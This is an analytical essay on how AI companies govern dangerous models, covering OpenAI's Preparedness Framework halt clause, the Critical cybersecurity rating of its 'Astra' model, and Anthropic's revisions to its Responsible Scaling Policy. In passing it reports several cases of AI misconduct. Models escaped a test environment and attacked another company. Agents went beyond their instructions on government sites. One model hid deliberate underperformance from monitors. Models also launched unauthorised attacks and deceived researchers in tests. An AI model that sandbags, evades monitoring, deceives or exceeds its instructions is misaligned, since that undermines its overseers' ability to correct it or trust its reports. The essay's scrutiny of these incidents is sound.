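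The framework mentions several bodies that oversee responses to dangerous capabilities, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. These are internal councils, so the consent comes from colleagues of the people who built the model. The framework doesn't set out what happens if Google's chief executive disagrees with them, or whether anyone would record the disagreement. OpenAI's rules are weaker but clearer on the first point, because Appendix B states that its chief executive can overrule the group.

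### What a record costs the person who signs it

An executive who must record an override is still free to make it, but the requirement can change her decision because it changes what she stands to lose.

A hypothetical company expects to gain $10 million from a launch and to lose $5 million on average through lawsuits and departing customers if the model does harm. Its reviewers advise waiting for better safeguards. The chief executive overrides them because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

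Now suppose the company's rules require her to sign a statement saying that she overrode the reviewers and why. If the model does serious harm and the statement reaches a court, a regulator or an angry board, the company will face an extra penalty of 150 for having ignored a warning. She puts the chance of this at 5 per cent. The signed statement therefore raises the expected cost by 7.5 (0.05 × 150) to 12.5, and she waits because that is more than the launch is worth.

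The 5 per cent is two probabilities multiplied together, for example a 10 per cent chance of serious harm and then a 50 per cent chance that someone who can punish the company reads the statement. In the table, the first figure stays the same and the second changes.

| Chance that someone able to punish reads the record after harm | Chance of the penalty | Expected cost of launching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
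| No record | 0 | 5 | Launch |
| 10% | 1% | 6.5 | Launch |
| 30% | 3% | 9.5 | Launch |
| 50% | 5% | 12.5 | Wait |

The chief executive changes her mind only if the chance of the penalty is above about 3.3 per cent (5 ÷ 150), which requires a better than one-in-three chance that someone reads her statement. If the statement stays in a locked file, it takes her a few minutes to type and has no other consequence for her.

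In this example, the record also stops the launch if the reviewers were being overcautious, and the company then gives up an expected profit of 5 for no benefit. The statement should therefore include reasons. A regulator who finds that the chief executive consulted two outside experts and answered each of the reviewers' points may decide not to punish her, even if things went badly. If she expects that, she can still make a well-founded override, and the penalty mostly deters overrides she could not explain.

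People will also try to avoid creating the record. An executive who doesn't want to sign an override has a reason to pressure the reviewers until they agree with her, or to have someone soften their report before she receives it. She might also launch without asking them, as OpenAI's filibuster clause would allow. The company's lawyers may prefer to talk rather than write a memo. So the rule needs to cover launches without a review as well as launches against the reviewers' advice, and the reviewers have to file their conclusion before they know what the chief executive wants.

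At OpenAI, the people best placed to read a record of why reviewers were overruled are the directors on the Safety and Security Committee, who can demand reports, and employees, who can request summaries. The directors' proceedings are confidential, so an executive would have little reason to fear embarrassment outside the boardroom. Employees have shown they can put enormous pressure on the company, but they have to be willing to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, that the way the company handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they believed their contacts with outside organisations had been within the scope of their jobs.

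That account comes from one side of an employment dispute, and they may be wrong about how their colleagues feel. But the chief executive in the example acts on her own estimate of the chance of a penalty. If she thinks employees who read the summary will keep quiet about it, she may put that chance at 2 per cent instead of 5. The expected cost of launching is then 8, so she launches.

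## What did OpenAI do when a model crossed its written limit?

OpenAI's leaders can reject their reviewers' advice, but until the summer of 2026 they had never had to apply the strictest rule in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets two capability thresholds in each category it tracks. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches the lower threshold, High, and during development if it reaches the upper one, Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it released Astra to the public 27 days later.

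### The halt clause

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. The fear is that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

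OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". At the time it had described safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones, so it would have had to stop development if a model reached Critical.

Read literally, the clause would let OpenAI resume development once it had "specified" safeguards by describing them in writing, before building them or showing that they work. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, which should rule that out. But OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

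The clause also leaves open what counts as further development. It could cover only more training of the Critical model, or also its use by staff and the training of its successors. It is also unclear whether a strong suspicion that a model is Critical is enough to trigger the halt. The framework calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it ties the halt to reaching the threshold.

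OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and an update could have settled these points. On 18 August, 11 days after the warning about Astra, the company was still promising to update it.

### From a warning to a release

OpenAI had already paused some training that summer for a separate reason. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, which stopped some of Astra's training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to harden its research systems and monitor more of them.

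The warning about Astra came from tests in early August. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities, and it published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra only where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

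Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI could fairly reply that it only suspected Astra had crossed the limit, and that stopping all work would also have stopped the tests needed to confirm this. Even so, OpenAI was interpreting its own rule, and it chose a reading that let some of the work continue.

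On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI had also introduced monitoring that pages staff when a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and tests continued.

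OpenAI restarted that large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

The halt clause may therefore never have formally taken effect. By the time OpenAI officially classed the model as Critical, it had already decided that its safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model. It had partially restricted the model for 25 days before that, as a precaution in case the model was classed as Critical.

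OpenAI deserves some credit for the classification, because the evidence was mixed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the core of a well-protected operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours. It also broke into a web browser in 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version.

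Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the lack of such an attack as a reason to keep Astra at High.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra and restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to approved users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) added that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a working demonstration of an exploit under the standard settings and 92 per cent under the settings for approved defenders.

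### Were the safeguards good enough?

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Four outside companies also looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

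The evidence on monitoring was worse. One of OpenAI's main protections is a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one experiment, researchers told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would deceive anyone unprompted, only that OpenAI could not count on catching it if it did.

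The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time before the launch and did not finish testing the model on tasks in which it acts with some independence. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, the institute published results from simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some of them, Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

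The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it had described as real. Attacks in a simulation don't prove that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra.

 

They fit poorly with OpenAI's description of Astra on 1 September as its most aligned model to date. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

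### The team that used to run the tests

The Financial Times reported on 17 August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team about a week before the warning about Astra, the first Critical finding. The team was responsible for such findings. According to Constantin, the newspaper said the company described the move as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

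OpenAI said the team still existed, under its head of safety, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring, saying it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist.

Brockman's argument has some merit. Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model will hear about problems earlier than a separate team that receives the finished product. They may also find it harder to tell those colleagues to stop. The system card shows that OpenAI continued to test Astra in great detail, so the reorganisation did not end the work. It is much harder to tell from outside how the reorganisation affected the conclusions.

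### A second pause and a cancelled release

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, the agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The timing suggests that the pause was connected to the incidents, but the statement Condon quotes does not confirm this.

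OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is even looser than the halt clause, which at least requires the company to specify a standard.

Then, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

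GPT-6.1 Astra is not known to have crossed any new capability threshold. The framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, but this model failed because of its behavior. Under the framework, a company can cite few signs of deception as part of its case that a model is safe, but the framework doesn't set a passing score. Press accounts don't give one either, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

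OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model, which it planned to use for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings that had stopped this release.

### Who made each decision

The table separates what OpenAI put in its own documents from what reporters learned.

| 2026 | Decision | Known decision-maker | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | Pause some training for two weeks | "OpenAI" | Company statement |
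| 7 August | Pause Astra work that fell short on security | "OpenAI" | Company statement |
| 28 August | Restart the large training run | "OpenAI" | Company statement |
| 1 September | Class Astra as Critical | "OpenAI" | Company statement |
| 3 September | Release Astra | Leadership, with a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | System card |
| Late September | Pause training again | "OpenAI" | Press report quoting the company |
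| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | "OpenAI"; Saachi Jain, its head of safety, explained why | Press reports |

Only the decision to release Astra is documented, and only in one sentence. OpenAI wrote in the system card that an internal report on safeguards informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This suggests that the two agreed, but the sentence would also be true if the group had asked for another month of testing and the leadership had decided against it.

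Neither that sentence nor the company's statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September mention the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have examined everything closely, or it may have received a briefing and raised no objection. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made the finding that Astra was Critical, but the 1 September statement attributes it only to "we".

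### Did the rule work?

On a favourable reading, the framework worked as OpenAI designed it to. After tests produced alarming results, OpenAI announced them within a day, stopped risky work, and improved security before resuming it. The company accepted delays to its research and applied the Critical label even though an outside tester's results gave it grounds to dispute that label. Without a written threshold, staff would have had to argue about whether Astra's results were alarming enough to justify any of these steps.

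On a more sceptical reading, the rule could guide OpenAI's leaders but not stop them, because they could decide when the evidence was strong enough to call Astra Critical, how much work had to stop in the meantime, and which safeguards would be sufficient. Sam Altman's explanation supports this reading. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that abilities were outstripping safety and alignment, which makes the rule depend on the leaders' own judgement.

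The favourable reading is a convincing account of the company's conduct, but the sceptical one is more convincing about how much the rule mattered. OpenAI had so many other reasons to slow down that August that its leaders might well have done much the same without a framework. Its models had just attacked another company, and a second incident involving a more capable model could have been disastrous for OpenAI.

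Outsiders can learn little from the episode about whether the rule was binding, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a company bound by its rule would have held Astra back in 95 per cent of cases like this one, and that a company whose leaders did what they thought best would have done so in 80 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then be about 54 per cent sure that the rule was binding (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). If the leaders had badly wanted to continue, the figures might instead be 90 per cent for the bound company and 20 per cent for the other, and seeing the company stop would raise that confidence to about 82 per cent. The public record contains no clear case of the company stopping when its leaders badly wanted to continue.

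GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since cancelling it had an obvious commercial cost. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this. He also responds to the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, citing signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

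But Jackson, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, thought it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He argued that the company had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and that competitors might not show the same restraint. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether companies could release them. His objection holds even if OpenAI's leaders acted in good faith, because the public would still be relying on them to do so next time.

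### Evidence that would help decide

The most useful document would be the Critical standard itself, with the date OpenAI finished writing it. The date would show whether OpenAI set the standard before testing Astra's safeguards, when the model could still have failed, or after seeing the results, when its leaders could have chosen a standard they knew Astra would meet.

The text of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would show whether the leadership followed it. If the group recommended waiting and the release still went ahead on 3 September, that would be strong evidence for the sceptical reading. A recommendation to release would be weaker evidence for the favourable reading, because the chief executive or his delegate appoints the group.

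OpenAI could also publish how much of Astra's development stopped. "Halt" would be a reasonable word if the computing power devoted to the model fell by 90 per cent in the week after 7 August, but a fall of 10 per cent would mean that the company had mostly carried on. OpenAI could publish the original launch date too, because a delay of 27 days means little if it had never planned to release Astra before September.

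The best check on GPT-6.1 Astra would be to run the same alignment tests, with the same pass mark, on the next release built on its base model. A clear improvement would suggest that OpenAI had fixed the problem, while similar scores would suggest that it had relaxed its standard. An outside evaluator should run the tests and add some new ones, since a company can train a model to pass known tests.

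Much of this evidence should already exist, because OpenAI has promised to keep records of the Safety Advisory Group's work. Some of it has to stay confidential because it could help attackers, but disclosing the date of the Critical standard would not help them.

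## Can a company be bound by rules it can rewrite?

OpenAI's halt clause left its leaders to decide what counted as halting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a plainer rule that it would not train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but it replaced that rule in February 2026.

The rule was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. Because Anthropic logs the changes publicly, the policy is an unusually good test of whether a company can bind itself with a document it is free to amend.

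### If this ability, then these safeguards

Anthropic's original policy listed dangerous abilities and matched each to a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, traces these elements through every version up to 2.2.

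The conditional pause was cleverer than a flat promise to stop, because the company could avoid pausing by doing the safety work. Suppose a model will reach a threshold in six months and the safeguards will take nine. Even managers who care only about the launch date have a reason to lend the security team 50 engineers. Anthropic calls this effect a "forcing function" and still counts it among the policy's successes.

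The managers can also avoid the pause by changing the policy. Suppose that weakening it would cost the company $3 billion in departing staff, lost customers and public anger. Pausing would be cheaper than rewriting the policy if the pause cost $1 billion, but not if it cost $10 billion. A rule that a company can rewrite therefore gives it a financial reason to comply only while complying costs less than rewriting. The rule may hold for years while pauses are cheap, then fail once the company is large and its rivals are close, which is also when its models are likely to be most dangerous.

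Anthropic amended its policy early on, after some very small breaches. Its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may well be right, and few companies would publicly admit to being three days late. But the deadline did little to bind the company, which missed it and then extended it.

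### What the revisions changed

| Version | Before | After | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside whom a state has compromised | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
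| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Public goals and regular risk reports, with a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out a threshold |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them, and a narrower definition of automated research applies | One week before the cut-off date for the August report |

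Version 2.1 also added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, so it didn't only loosen the policy. Anthropic called version 2.2 minor and gave a sensible reason: the danger it had in mind was large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them make weapons, not a rogue employee stealing the model. But version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before Anthropic released the first model under it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was correcting a badly drafted rule or relaxing one it was about to break.

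Version 3.0 changed far more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and put the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

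Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must delay until it matches them.

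Neither duty applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. This is the situation Anthropic says it fears, and probably the most likely one. Version 3.1 added a sentence to clarify that the company may still pause in that case, but the policy does not require it to.

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 two weeks after writing, on 10 February, that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The timing was probably not as bad as it looks, because crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, and Anthropic had already started publishing similar reports. The threshold above it, for dramatically accelerating AI progress, had its own required safeguards and was more likely to cause a pause.

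Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The changelog gives reasons for the revisions but doesn't record any votes or the Trust's advice. Anthropic has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. If changes took effect only 90 days after publication, the insider exclusion would not have applied when Claude Opus 4 came out.

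### A threshold moved, then met

The definition of automated research has changed several times. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If the effective scale of AI training grows by a factor of 9 in a normal year, it grows by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a doubled year.

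The July revision settled how the threshold applies when AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the best sustained pace before AI helped was 9× a year, and that it would now have fallen to 3× without AI but remains at 9× with it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, since two years at 3× yield the same progress as one year at 9×. But the overall pace is no faster than before, so under version 3.4 Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. The company's reason is that the threshold should catch runaway self-improvement, not a steady pace.

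The definition is defensible, but the company adopted it on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for its next report, when the measurement was very close to the threshold. The public version of that report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

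If Anthropic was trying to avoid the threshold, it had stopped by 10 November, when it told investors in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the filing was about a trend rather than that one model. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which listed nothing newer than the August report.

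The announcement did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under the policy, the company plans at this stage to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for trouble, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. According to the filing, Anthropic was also "evaluating the implications". It is unclear whether the company even has to get an outside review. That duty applies to a heavily redacted report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's finding was about a trend. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret such points.

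Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have needed matching safeguards before Anthropic could continue. The two thresholds are worded differently, so the old one might not have applied in November. If it had, the company would have had to show that its safeguards were ready, pause, or rewrite the rule in full view of investors.

### Who can stop a Claude release

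The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the policy, approves relevant decisions about training and release, and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may do next. The literal wording gives each of them a veto, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and it doesn't give the officer a fixed term or protection from dismissal. An officer who refused to approve a decision would be relying on Amodei to accept the refusal.

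| | Can it stop a release? | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Proposes changes to the policy |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | On paper, by withholding approval | Interprets the policy and proposes changes |
| Board | Yes, by instructing the chief executive, but it must give prior approval in only one case | Approves changes to the policy |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only in the same one case | Elects most directors, requests outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
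| Outside reviewers | No | Publish their disagreements |

The one case concerns marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must first approve the risk report. OpenAI's framework gives its directors no similar power. The requirement also covers the argument that most needs an independent check, since any company in a race can make it.

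However, Anthropic's executives can avoid the requirement by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms. They then don't have to compare themselves with anyone, and the Trust hears about the decision only afterwards. The people who write the assessment therefore have some influence over who gets to approve it.

The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors and are meant to have no financial stake in the company. It also states that a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

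The right to appoint directors to Anthropic's board is useful only if the Trust uses it. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats in October, shortly before the listing. The Trust could fill four but had left one vacant, so if its three directors had opposed the other three, the chief executive, Amodei, would have broken the tie. The trust agreement isn't public, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

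Version 3.2, in April 2026, lets the Trust ask for an outside review of all or part of any risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Before this, trustees who doubted a report had to rely on the people who wrote it or take the drastic step of changing the board. The Trust had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority over directors, but little knowledge of its own. The reviews and briefings give it a way to become informed.

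An outside review may still arrive too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers after its executives have approved it and within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It asks the reviewers for comments within 30 days. The company eventually wants outside reviews to be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but for now a model could be in use for more than a month before the reviewers publish anything.

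### How Anthropic accepted a risk in August

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of mid-July. One of them, Model 2, was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. System cards do not normally cover unreleased models, but a model that helps to build its successors could do harm even if it is never released.

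The report describes the review that Anthropic carries out before it lets staff use a model, but outsiders get their information later. If the company decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next risk report, it must also consider whether its decisions to start using such models still seem reasonable. This is a useful discipline because executives know they will have to defend the decision within months, but it can't stop anyone from using the model in the meantime.

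The chapter on misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, sets out an argument with eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", and another is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 per cent, the remaining risk is 0.8 per cent (0.02 × 0.4). A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 per cent, with the same 60 per cent, gets 2 per cent. Both readers might call the risk low but disagree about whether to accept it.

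The overall rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low" in February to "low". A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that none of the four ratings exceeded "low", and that the company was less sure of its rating for automated research because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Because the ratings were "low" at most, the company had little reason to rely on marginal risk, the argument that would have required the Trust's consent.

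Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer accept the risk by approving the report, which has to explain whether the benefits justify the dangers. They then send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it. At Google, a director could allegedly remove a recommendation against releasing Bard before executives saw it, whereas Anthropic's board should receive critics' comments along with the decision. This is close to a documented override, although the public doesn't see the comments. The report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and not an independent reviewer.

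The most damaging disclosure was that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons, in place since May 2025, did not run on contractors' conversations with its models for the first eleven months. There were 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old policy, under which Anthropic promised to release nothing without adequate safeguards, was in force for most of that time, but this strict rule did not help because Anthropic had not noticed that the filters were off for contractors.

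Anthropic can fairly claim the disclosure as a success for the new system. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to. He added the condition that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst. Outside reviewers can partly check that. For the February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

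### Would pausing alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic justifies dropping the unilateral pause by arguing that the danger comes from all developers together. It says that if a careful company stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. The company also found lists of required safeguards too rigid, because it could not predict years ahead which ones would work.

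The main argument depends on how much rivals would gain from the pause. Suppose that in a given year a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 3, for a total of about 4. If the careful company pauses, some of its customers, investors and staff move to its rival. The pause lowers the total risk if the rival's share rises to 3.5 points, but raises it if the share rises to 4.5. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if the pause adds more risk elsewhere than it removes at Anthropic. The company gives no estimate of this in its policy, where it concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

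Another of Anthropic's beliefs weakens the argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices spread to others. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over, and writes that other companies then become much more interested in it. He considers such effects very strong. If so, a visible pause should also put some pressure on rivals. Amodei could reply that companies give up much less by copying a testing method than by copying a pause. That is true, but it implies that the race to the top works best for the measures that require the least sacrifice.

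Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* in late November that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the company's position to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 would not be enough and that the driver has to stop, because he doesn't know where the edge is. But the comparison includes only one car, so it doesn't answer Anthropic's point about rivals.

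Some critics object less to the policy's content than to the fact that Anthropic wrote it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Anthropic partly agrees. It says in its policy that having third parties judge developers' safety arguments would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

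Anthropic gave up a real constraint in February when it removed the only part of its policy that required it to stop regardless of what its rivals did. It removed the rule before any rival had taken advantage of a pause. The evidence doesn't show that it did so because the rule had become burdensome, since nobody outside the company knows whether a pause was near. Anthropic is right that the public has learned more from its reports than from the old promise, but it could have published the reports and kept the promise.

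### What Anthropic's restraint has cost

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. One instance is the company's delay of general access to its Mythos-class models. Keeping a leading product from most customers must have cost Anthropic some revenue, and the policy did not obviously require it. But the delay did not limit what Anthropic built next, and by mid-July the company had a more capable model.

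On 30 November Amodei announced a delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei's essay on the pretraining delay, but some reports, including Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause on releases. Customers could go on using Anthropic's existing models. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

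Delaying pretraining is in one way a stronger step than delaying a release, because it prevents the more capable model from existing, even inside the company. Moving the staff is also more convincing than a statement of concern, since those people can't do both jobs. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic did not intend in October to slow down on its own, but a month later it did slow down slightly.

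The cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay to its next model reduced sales by a tenth over that period, it would lose nearly $800 million. By comparison, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales that month. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, since Nolan reported that the shares jumped on the news. They may have thought that a reputation for safety was worth more than six weeks, or that the delay would change little.

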